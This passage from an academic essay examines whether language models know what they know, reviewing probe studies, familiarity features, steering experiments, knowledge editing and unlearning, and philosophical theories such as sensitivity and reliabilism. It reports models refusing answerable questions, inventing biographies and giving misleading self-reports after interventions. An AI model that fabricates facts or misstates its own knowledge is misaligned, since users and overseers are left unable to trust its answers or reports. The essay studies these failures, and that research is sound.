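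So consistent errors can leave a trace inside a model, but it is less clear that these probes detect the error itself. Wang's probes did nearly as well (0.70 to 0.73) when they read the model's state before it had written any of its answer. They did worse, by 0.07 to 0.16, when Wang trained them on one set of financial questions and tested them on another. We would expect this if the probes had learned which types of question a model tends to get wrong, such as those where it is likely to confuse an increase with a decrease. Like the accuracy tracking that Yax and colleagues found, this would be a record of past performance that works best on questions like those it was learned from.

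The best evidence that a model can doubt an answer it was inclined to give comes from asking it to judge the answer afterward. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, always with its most probable words, and then say whether each answer was correct. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Among the wrong answers, the confidence Gemma had stated earlier predicted which ones it would reject (an AUROC of 0.74), but the probability it had given the answer didn't (0.48). These results count against the argument in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) that introspection can't reveal a model's errors because a model that is wrong has already committed itself to the wrong answer.

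They liken this to the difference between recalling a name and recognising that a name is wrong. In terms of the formula, P(True | a) differed from π(a), as it must if a prediction is to do more than follow consistency. The experiment didn't measure how Gemma's answers would have varied between samples, so it isn't certain how many of the rejected mistakes Gemma would have repeated every time. Gemma was also given the answer, whereas Yax and colleagues' models had to make their predictions without one.

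Whether a model can detect its own firm error probably depends on what else it has stored. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge. Such a model has something to check its answer against, like a person who says Australia's capital is Sydney and then remembers a school trip to the parliament in Canberra. But if everything a model has stored about Australia is consistent with Sydney being the capital, it won't find the mistake by examining its own states, however well it does so.

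Detecting these repeated errors then requires information from outside the model, such as a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen 2.5 14B repeated in every sample, and Tan and colleagues' probes improved when they added a second model's internal states. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. But a second model is less useful when it has learned the same mistake. Ding found 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, and on 10 of them they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as expected from how often each model chose each letter.

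## Familiarity signals inside language models

Answer consistency depends on how strongly a model favours one answer. A model might also estimate its chance of answering correctly from a simpler cue, whether it recognises the person or thing the question is about. When asked where the basketball player LeBron James was born, it could register that the name is familiar before retrieving a birthplace. People use a similar cue when a familiar-looking question gives them a feeling of knowing. A familiarity signal is an internal state that marks a name or topic as recognised, regardless of what facts the model can recall about it.

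Researchers have found familiarity signals in several models and have made models refuse questions or invent answers by changing those signals. Because the signals affect what a model does, they are better candidates for its own estimate of what it knows than a number that researchers can read with a probe but the model doesn't use. However, it is less clear that the signals are about knowledge.

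### Features for known and unknown names

It is hard to tell what the numbers in a model's internal states represent just by looking at them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break such a state into simpler parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each state x as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed offset and each a measures how active a direction is. The training penalises the autoencoder both for reproducing x badly and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the a's are zero for any given state. The directions, or features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular sport. Researchers can also strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the state while the model runs. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so its training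 doesn't steer it towards signs of knowledge.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for familiarity signals among the features of Google's Gemma 2 models. They had the model complete statements about each of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

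They then looked at the model's state at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by taking the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.85 for players. Because they wanted features that worked for every kind of entity, they judged each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" feature was active on LeBron James and on the film *12 Angry Men*. The top "unknown" feature was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown and on "20 Angry Men".

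Two checks support the labels. On 283 songs released after the models' training, Gemma 2 2B's unknown feature was active 53% of the time and its known feature 6% of the time. The second check tested whether the features only register how predictable a word is, since the end of a famous title is easy to guess from its beginning. Across ordinary text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with predictability (at most 0.07).

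### Changing the signal

Without any intervention, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown feature, the model declined nearly all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that nothing could write to the feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. In one example, strengthening the feature also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

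The effect depended on the strength of the unknown feature. Gemma 2 2B had no information about a player called Leo Barnhorst but normally gave his birthplace as Berlin. Moderately strengthening the feature made the model reply that it had no access to personal details like birthplaces. Strengthening it much more made the replies begin to break down.

Strengthening the known feature had a smaller effect. It made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise have declined to discuss, but it reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions, and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B.

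The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, before Google trained it to chat and to decline questions it couldn't answer. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal. Before that, the signal may have controlled the retrieval of facts. Models use components called attention heads to move information between tokens, and some heads carry facts from a name to the place where the answer will appear. Given the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, for example, one head promoted the words "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown feature made them attend less even to a known name, and strengthening the known feature had the opposite effect. The evidence was weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown feature clearly reduced attention in only one of ten comparisons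 with random features.

This makes the refusals harder to interpret. If strengthening the "unknown" feature stops a model from retrieving facts about a famous player, its reply that it can't answer may be true. The intervention would have changed what the model can recall as well as its estimate of what it can recall.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown feature moved the answer towards "no", and strengthening the known feature moved it slightly towards "yes". Evidently, other factors besides this signal also affect what the model writes about its own knowledge.

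### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions like these. They used attribution graphs, which map how features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed the method on an 18-layer model.

The graphs suggested that Claude declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks something, unless features for known entities suppress it. The name Michael Jordan activates the known-entity features, so Claude answers that he plays basketball. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin leaves the default in place, and Claude apologises that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, Claude named a sport apparently at random.

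However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, got cleaner results from Gemma-4-12B, a later Google model. He found a single "familiarity" direction without an autoencoder, by averaging the model's states on questions about 42 famous Polish athletes and subtracting the average for 84 obscure or invented ones. Without any intervention, the model refused to identify 24% of the famous athletes and 73% of the others. Subtracting enough of the direction raised refusals on the famous athletes to 100%. Adding enough of it lowered refusals on the others to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for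 them. Smaller amounts had smaller effects. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

Brzezinka intervened on every token of the reply and tested the intervention on the same athletes he had used to find the direction. The result is therefore good evidence that the direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the model's ordinary refusals depend on a familiarity signal that arises as the model processes the question.

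In many models, familiarity signals don't guide refusal. Brzezinka compared Gemma with Qwen3 and two families of Polish-trained models, Bielik and PLLuM. On a larger set of people and cities, a probe could tell real names from invented ones in the largest model of each family, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. Yet only Gemma ever refused. The other three gave 1,600 answers each, a quarter of them about invented people and places. Even Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity, since it declined 52% to 64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, and 3% of the time on real cities. Whether a familiarity signal guides refusal seems to depend on how developers trained the model to respond, and in Bielik the signal may have no effect on the answers, even though a researcher can read it.

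### A familiar name and an unknown fact

A language model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Bielik models to identify each of 42 famous Polish athletes, five times per athlete. In every model, a probe that read the model's internal state at the end of the question separated the famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.99 or higher). The models did much worse at saying who the athletes were.

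| Parameters | Athletes with every answer correct (strict marking) | Athletes counted as correct (lenient marking) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model recognised famous athletes about as well as the largest did, but described them much less well. The strict marking exaggerates the problem, because it failed some answers only for being cut off at the length limit. Many of the other failed answers identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The familiarity signal therefore had some basis, since the model had some information about Lewandowski, though not enough to write an accurate sentence.

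Anthropic's researchers found a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined when they asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known. Some of the known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer about Karpathy too.

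The model's mistake is to infer too much from recognising Karpathy's name. It could reasonably conclude that it knows something about him, but recognition is only weak evidence that it knows the title of one of his papers, which the question requires. Similarly, someone who is sure they know an actor's face may have no idea where the actor was born.

Cheang and colleagues give some idea of how weak the evidence is. They grouped factual questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Llama 3 8B answered 5% of the questions correctly in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular one, so nearly half of its answers about the most popular subjects were still wrong.

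A prediction based only on popularity would resemble Predictor C, which used only whether a question was about history or chemistry. On 100 questions from each of these two groups, predicting 52% for the popular subjects and 5% for the others would give perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.79, though leaving out the middle group makes the task easier. But among the popular subjects, it couldn't separate the birthplaces the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

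A failure to answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can store facts they fail to recall when asked, and can sometimes pick out an answer they can't produce. The paper compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and finds that reasoning before answering helps recall. A strong familiarity signal followed by a wrong answer may then be like the confidence of a person who has a name in memory but can't recall it.

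### Judging the whole question

To know whether it can answer, a model needs a signal that depends on the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one by comparing questions that the chat model answered correctly with ones it got wrong, leaving out those it refused. One feature, measured before the model began its answer, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. This feature was also active on news reports, for example where the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". In that example the investigators don't know the cause, so the feature seems to represent that something is unknown without specifying to whom. This doesn't disqualify the feature, since people use the word "unknown" for both their own ignorance and other people's, but something else would have to specify that the ignorance is the model's own.

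Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied an explicit judgement by asking models "Can you answer this question correctly?" They measured the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call this score "feeling of knowing", a term from psychology, without implying that models feel anything.

To find where the judgement forms, Fu and colleagues disrupted it by corrupting the model's representation of the question's subject, then restored the original state one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the network recovered the judgement most. Earlier research had used the same method to trace stored facts to layers about a third of the way through. Fu and colleagues suggest that the judgement is therefore about the model's knowledge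 rather than part of recalling it. But any yes-or-no answer that depends on recognising the subject might form late, so the evidence would be stronger if a question such as "Is this person famous?" gave a different pattern.

The judgement was also only weakly related to what the models could recall. When Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but in six the judgement became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while the AUROC of the judgement fell from 0.739 to 0.519.

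On maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score moved closer to a definite yes or no as the model could see more of its own solution. Fu and colleagues compared these scores with the model's final verdict, not with whether it was right, so the experiment measured how settled the model's judgement became but not how accurate it was.

### What the signal represents

In one version of the abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues write that their features suggest that models "might have self-knowledge", meaning representations of their own capabilities. In the conference version of the paper, they write that the features show that models can have it. Both claims require the known-entity feature to mean something like "I can recall facts about this", but it might instead mean "this is famous" or "I have seen this name before".

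The researchers chose the features by sorting entities according to what the model could recall, which seems to favour reading the features as "I can recall facts about this". But most entities that a model can recall several facts about are also famous, and their names occur often in its training text. A feature that responded only to fame or repetition could have scored nearly as well. Entities with just one correct fact might have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers dropped them.

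The new songs are evidence against reading the features as "this is famous", at least if that means famous in the world, because a model's features can't reflect a song becoming a hit after training ends. "I have met this name before" fits more of the evidence. It explains why Claude's known-entity features were active for Karpathy when Claude couldn't name one of his papers, and why Gemma's unknown feature was active on "Michael Joordan", although any basketball fan could tell who was meant.

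Still, by the middle layers, a model's internal state for a familiar name usually also contains facts associated with that name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared a model's internal states on real and fictional people in otherwise identical prompts. The states for Tesla and Curie contained associations with alternating current and radioactivity. Those for the fictional people contained only fragments of their names, even though the model answered just as specifically about them. A feature that detected the presence of such facts would be active on almost the same names as one that detected familiarity.

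Intervening on individual facts could help show whether the known-entity feature tracks a familiar name or what the model can recall. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B whose suppression stops the model from recalling facts about one entity but leaves its recall of others intact. If researchers suppressed the neuron for Michael Jordan and the known-entity feature stayed active for him, the feature would be responding to his name rather than to what the model can recall about him. If the feature became inactive, that would be some evidence that it tracks recall, though the model might also need the neuron to recognise him. Training a model to forget particular facts would allow a similar test.

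Even a feature that reliably detected recallable facts wouldn't have to be about the model. In the base model, it may direct attention heads to names that have facts attached, and in that role it could describe the names rather than what the model knows. After chat training, whether the model declines to answer also depends on this feature. That makes it more like an estimate of the model's own abilities, but Hampton's monkeys also declined tests based on an internal signal, and they may have done so without thinking about their own memory.

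### A private signal of public fame

Observers without access to a model can't see its familiarity signal, but they can often guess it. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training data. Anyone who knows that Lewandowski is more famous than a lower-league goalkeeper can predict which of them a model will recognise. In a pilot study for his work on graded familiarity, Brzezinka found an average correlation of 0.75 between the strength of the signal and Wikipedia page views.

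In the main study, which sampled entities evenly from the obscure to the famous, this correlation was 0.57 for the largest Bielik model but only 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 for Qwen3-14B. Brzezinka also compared two PLLuM models with their base models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 for the Llama model and from 0.10 to 0.28 for the Mistral model. The training did not change how famous the athletes and writers were, so the signal must depend on the text each model was trained on.

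The signal also helped to predict which entities the largest Bielik and Qwen3 models would get wrong, even after Brzezinka adjusted for page views and the kind of entity. The Qwen3 result is fragile, because that model was mostly right about only seven of 240 entities. More seriously, page views are a poor measure of exposure. They count recent readers of Polish Wikipedia, whereas a model's familiarity depends on how often a name appeared in its training text. An outsider who could count those appearances, or a second model trained on similar text, might predict the errors just as well.

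A fairer comparison would use one Polish model's familiarity signal to predict another's mistakes. Ashuach and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a small lead for self-probes on factual questions, which could come from differences in familiarity between models. The most useful test cases would be names that are obscure to the public but common in one model's training text, such as the name of a minor novelist whose complete works were in Bielik's. An observer judging by fame would predict that Bielik can't answer any questions about the novelist, but a signal that depends on Bielik's training text could correctly indicate that it can answer some.

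## Whether self-prediction follows changes in what a model knows

Researchers can test whether a model's self-prediction depends on what it knows by teaching it the answer to a question it gets wrong. The wording of the question doesn't change, so an observer who goes only by the wording has no reason to expect the model to do better. But if the self-prediction depends on what the model knows, the model's estimate of its chance of answering correctly should rise, then fall again if the researchers remove the fact.

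### Nozick's condition

In 1981, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that someone who knows that p would not believe p if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. William fails it, because he would have believed that the coin would land tails even if it were going to land heads. For second-order knowledge, p is "the model knows the answer", so the model must be such that it wouldn't predict success if it didn't know the answer. Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance of correctly naming the capital of Australia only because questions about capital cities are easy. It fails this condition, because it would still give 90% if it had never learned about Canberra.

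A companion condition to sensitivity requires that the person would believe p if p were true. Removing a fact from a model tests sensitivity, and adding one tests the companion condition.

Nozick applied both conditions to a fixed method of forming the belief. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, her relatives would tell her he was well to spare her worry, so she would believe it anyway. Nozick still counts her as knowing, because in that case she wouldn't have formed the belief by looking at him. For a self-prediction, keeping the method fixed means that whatever produces the prediction isn't retrained when what the model knows is changed. Retraining would supply new labels showing which questions the model can now answer.

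Many philosophers doubt that knowledge requires sensitivity. In an example from Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and seems to know that it will soon be in the basement. If the bag had snagged, they would still have believed this. The adult who infers that she knows the capital of France because nearly everyone does is in a similar position. So a self-prediction that doesn't follow changes in what the model knows might still be second-order knowledge. But it would also fit the rival reading, that the model only estimates how hard the question is.

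### How to run the test

The test has five steps:

1. Record how often the model answers each of a set of questions correctly, and what it predicts.
2. Train an outside observer on that record, using only the wording of the questions.
3. Add or remove the answers to some of the questions and leave the rest alone. Researchers can do this by fine-tuning, by editing (changing the weights that seem to hold a particular fact) or by unlearning (training a model to lose facts).
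4. Measure the model's accuracy again, to confirm that the change worked.
5. Collect new self-predictions from the same predictor, and compare them with the observer's.

Suppose a model answers five of 100 obscure questions correctly and gives itself a 10% chance on each. Researchers then teach it the answers, and it gets 90 right. If its predictions rise to 85%, they have followed the change in what it knows. If they stay at 10%, they depended on the questions, which haven't changed. An observer who has only the old record will still predict about 5%.

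After the training, the prediction that rose has a Brier score of 0.09, and the one that didn't change has a Brier score of 0.73. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 because each prediction is the same for every question.

A rise doesn't by itself show that the prediction depends on knowing the answer, because training on a fact also makes its wording familiar and may make the model more confident about everything. Suppose the 100 questions ask where obscure people were born. Researchers could also ask for the same people's birth years and for other obscure people's birthplaces, without teaching the model either.

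| | Birthplaces the model was taught | Birth years of the same people | Birthplaces of other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5% → 90% | 5% → 5% | 5% → 5% |
| Prediction based on knowing the answer | 0.10 → 0.85 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Prediction based on a familiar name | 0.10 → 0.85 | 0.10 → 0.85 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Prediction based on general confidence | 0.10 → 0.85 | 0.10 → 0.85 | 0.10 → 0.85 |
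| Prediction based on the question's difficulty | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.10 |

Even if the model's prediction rose only for the birthplaces it was taught, the rise might depend on the model having seen those exact questions in training. Researchers could check this by training another copy of the model on the same questions without the answers.

A model's stated confidence may reflect how familiar a subject is rather than whether the model knows the fact in question. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's stated confidence correlated at 0.31 with how famous the subject of a question was and at 0.21 with whether the model knew the fact. For Claude, the two correlations were about equal. Among obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame and only weakly related to knowing the fact, which explained about 2% of the variation in confidence.

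Researchers also need to check that an edit has changed the model's knowledge and not just one of its responses. Xie, Cao and colleagues, in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that edited models that do almost perfectly on the usual tests still tend to produce the original fact. Edited models can also give the new answer to the wrong questions. *REACT* (2025) describes a model that, after an edit about which team the basketball player Luka Doncic plays for, gives "Lakers" a high probability even when asked about his teammates. If such a model still gave itself a low chance of answering the edited question correctly, it would be wrong about its accuracy on that question but might be right that it doesn't know the fact.

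A test of whether self-prediction follows changes in a model's knowledge has to run the predictor on the changed model. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, a copy of each model with added weights made the predictions, so teaching the original new facts would not have changed the copy's predictions. A fair test would attach the same added weights to the updated model.

The comparison with an outside observer matters because training can also make a model easier for outsiders to predict. After Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour, the models' self-reports improved on one test. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of the trained models' behaviour, because training had made them more typical. Blandfort and Pawar counted the improvement in self-reports as specific to the model only where it exceeded the improvement in this outside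 prediction.

### Adding an article or a hint

Kadavath and colleagues gave their models new information without changing their weights. For example, giving the model a Wikipedia article raised P(IK) on the rodeo question. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across many trivia questions, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

They also added hints to maths word problems. P(IK) generally rose as the hints included more of a correct solution. Hints taken from the model's own failed attempts led to lower P(IK) than good hints, though they still partly misled the model. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK), so the model wasn't simply treating extra text as a sign that it would succeed.

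This is weaker evidence than a change in the weights would be, because an outside observer can also read the articles and hints but would see nothing new if researchers changed the weights. Kadavath and colleagues take their results to suggest a connection between how models use text in front of them and how they store long-term memories. If so, P(IK) might respond to stored facts in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

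Added text can also change a model's self-prediction with little relation to its accuracy. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether it could answer a question, then put short texts that didn't contain the answer before 1,460 trivia questions. Unrelated words cut the average judgement from 0.60 to 0.18, while accuracy rose from 41% to 42%. False sentences on a related subject raised the average judgement to 0.77, but accuracy fell to 40%. The drop that Kadavath and colleagues saw after irrelevant hints may therefore have been a reaction to the hints' irrelevance, whether or not they made the problems harder for the model.

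### Teaching a model new facts

In Fu and colleagues' earlier comparison, most models became worse at judging their own answers after learning new facts through ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers also tried a gentler method on Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered 5,000 trivia questions, and they replaced only the incorrect part of each wrong answer, then trained the model on the answers. They set aside another 1,000 questions.

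Accuracy on the taught questions rose from 68% to 97%. But among the questions the model could answer, the share it said it couldn't rose from 11% to 32%. Combining the paper's error rates gives the share of all questions the model said it could answer.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "I can answer" before | "I can answer" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught questions | 68% | 97% | 81% | 68% |
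| Other questions | 67% | 68% | 81% | 68% |

The model's judgement changed by the same amount whether or not it had learned the answer, and in the wrong direction for the questions it had learned. It seems to have lost confidence in general. The shares count any score above 0.5 as a "yes", so they could hide smaller differences, but they show no sign that the judgement followed the new knowledge.

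Fu and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make the judgement. They saved copies of the model at different stages of learning and trained the adapter on all of them. A question the model got wrong at first and right later had different labels at those stages, so the adapter couldn't get both labels right from the wording alone. With the adapter, the model classified about 79% of the taught questions and 71% of the others as ones it could answer. This gap is in the right direction but much smaller than the gap in accuracy. Part of it may come from a learned record of past performance, because the adapter had also trained on the taught questions.

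In the experiment that came closest to the full test, researchers taught a model three batches of facts in turn and left the adapter from the first round unchanged. On 1,000 held-out questions, this adapter's AUROC fell from 0.798 after the first batch to 0.754 after the third. Among questions the model got wrong, the share that the adapter predicted it could answer rose from 46% to 75%. With an adapter retrained after each batch, AUROC stayed at about 0.80 and that share ended at 20%. So an old predictor becomes less reliable as the model changes. But the model had never learned the answers to these 1,000 questions, so the scores don't show whether the fixed adapter's predictions rose for facts the model had just learned.

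Fu and colleagues also used an editing method called MEMIT to insert 200 facts. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC of the model's judgement fell from 0.594 to 0.553. As in the example of the 100 questions, AUROC would miss a rise that was the same for every fact, so the average judgement would have been more informative. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) reports that editing makes models less confident than their accuracy warrants, which suggests that confidence lags behind accuracy. But the study measured the probabilities that models gave to their predictions, not what models predict about their own success.

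Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to rule out familiarity by teaching a small Qwen model facts about invented events. Its accuracy rose from 1.5% to 51.6%. They asked the model separately whether it knew each answer, and used a form of d′ to compare how often it said "yes" when its answer was right and when it was wrong. This measure was 0.23 before the model learned the facts and 0.20 afterwards, so the model got no better at telling which answers it knew. But d′, like AUROC, can stay the same when a model says "yes" more often overall. The paper also reports how often the "yes" or "no" matched the result, and these figures imply that the share of "yes" replies rose from about 23% to at least 45%. On average, then, the replies moved in the right direction. Familiarity could explain this, because the model had never seen the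 invented events before training but had seen them many times by the end.

Park and colleagues then trained the model to report whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. They repeatedly made slightly altered copies of the model and moved its weights towards those of the copies that answered well and reported accurately. On the invented facts, d′ rose to 0.65. They conclude that the training connected the model's reports to its newly acquired knowledge.

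The other scores make this doubtful. The model got 48.91% of the questions wrong, and its replies matched the result on 48.97%. Those figures fit a d′ of 0.65 only if it said "no" to nearly every question, including nearly all those it answered correctly. The higher d′ therefore depends on very few "yes" replies. The model was also trained in self-reports after it learned the facts, so the experiment didn't keep the predictor fixed.

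### Removing facts

If researchers made a model forget that Canberra is Australia's capital, a question about the capital would look as easy as before. If the model then predicted that it was less likely to answer correctly, the question's difficulty could not easily explain the change. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) defines successful removal as leaving a model as uncertain as one never trained on the fact. It treats refusing to answer as a sign of success, since a well-behaved model should decline when it doesn't know. But this assumes that losing the fact would lead the model to refuse.

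Self-predictions mostly don't follow changes in what a model knows, according to *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026). The study removed knowledge of hazardous biology from two models. One method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal states on the chosen topic. It removed the knowledge effectively, but the share of questions that the model declined or answered with doubt fell from 1.85% to 1.36%. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, the model invented a description. However, refusals are a crude measure of self-prediction, because the original model hardly ever declined either, and a model could have a low P(IK) and answer anyway.

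Other methods produced misleading signs of self-knowledge. Models trained with gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less probable, often chose "I don't know" when it was the last option in a multiple-choice question. They chose the last option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California." When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the models chose "I don't know" about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Models trained by another method to say "I don't know" did so, but they still picked many of the right answers in multiple-choice tests. If such a model's predicted accuracy fell as it began refusing, the prediction would be wrong about what the model knew. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the same two failures, invented answers and refusals despite intact knowledge, in models that also process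 images.

Familiarity signals don't reliably change when a model unlearns something, either. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used gradient ascent to stop Llama 3.1 8B from answering questions about 20 people. The features for known names became somewhat less active, but the features for unknown names didn't become more active.

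The knowledge may still have been there, so this is not necessarily a failure to register its loss. The model's internal state at a person's name pointed to nearly as many words associated with that person as before. The signal was right if "known" means that the model has stored information about someone, but wrong if it means that the model will answer correctly.

Yamashita and colleagues' method changes the familiarity signal directly, by training the model to treat a name such as Stephen King as unknown. Llama's accuracy on questions about 100 people fell from 80% to 38%. This fits the earlier evidence that familiarity signals help control how the model retrieves facts. But it is the reverse of testing whether self-prediction follows changes in knowledge, because the researchers changed the signal and measured what the model could recall.

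A model's confidence in a fact can fall when researchers try to make the model unlearn it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, had models choose "yes", "no" or "unknown" for statements such as that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the entropy of one model's answer to this statement rose from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, out of a possible 1.58, which shows lower confidence. Another model could still infer the fact from related facts that the first had kept, so it isn't clear that unlearning had removed it. The entropy also measures confidence in the statement itself, which unlearning tries to change, so researchers would still need to ask the model separately to predict whether it will answer correctly.

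### The missing experiments

Nobody has yet run the whole test. Studies of unlearning have measured refusals, internal features and confidence in the facts, but not whether a fixed predictor of the model's success gives lower estimates once the facts are gone. No one has taught a model one fact about each of many people and checked whether its predictions of success also rose for other facts about those people that it hadn't learned. The experiments that added facts did not include an outside observer working from the old record, though an observer who saw only the unchanged questions would have given the same estimates as before.

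Another missing experiment would replace a true answer with a false one. If researchers edited a model so that it always named Sydney as the capital of Australia, its accuracy on that question would fall to zero, but its answers would be as consistent as before. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that a trained self-prediction would often stay high. Fu and colleagues found something similar even with an adapter trained on a model whose knowledge was changing. Among 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 samples, the average judgement was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most, and 0.81 on the 31 questions where the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer. Such a predictor might give a low estimate if the model forgot Canberra and had to guess, but a high one if it had learned to say Sydney.

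## Whether reliable inference from cues gives second-order knowledge

Suppose the missing experiments showed that a model's self-predictions depend entirely on cues, such as how familiar a name is or how easy questions on a topic tend to be. The model might still know that it knows. A doctor can know that a child has measles by inferring it from a particular rash, even though any other doctor could make the same inference. If inference from cues can give knowledge of measles, it isn't obvious why it couldn't give a model knowledge of what it knows.

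### A pupil and her teacher's records

Reliabilism supports this answer more clearly than any other theory of knowledge. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, pointed out that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that the belief is justified. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still describes reliabilism as one of the leading theories of justification, though one with well-known problems.

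Even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so Goldman required only that a way of reasoning mostly give true conclusions when its premises are true, and that those premises be justified. An inferred belief can then be as well justified as one formed by looking.

Applied to self-prediction, the argument runs as follows:

1. A true belief that comes from a reliable process is knowledge.
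2. When a model knows an answer and predicts that it does, the prediction is a true belief about what it knows.
3. The process that produces the prediction is reliable.

So the model knows that it knows. Premise 1 simplifies Goldman's view, since he thought knowledge must also be free of certain kinds of luck. Premise 2 assumes that the prediction is the model's own belief and that it concerns knowledge, not just correct answers. The argument doesn't include introspection because KKp specifies what the model knows, not how it knows it.

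An example with a person makes this plausible. A nine-year-old who is frightened of maths assumes that she doesn't know her times tables. Her teacher shows her from the class records that she answered 198 of 200 questions correctly over the term and got 7 × 8 right every time. She concludes that she knows her tables after all. She already knew that 7 × 8 = 56, and now she knows that she knows it. Her mother sees the same records and learns the same thing. The girl used no evidence that her mother lacked, but it would be odd to say that only the mother now knows that the girl knows her tables.

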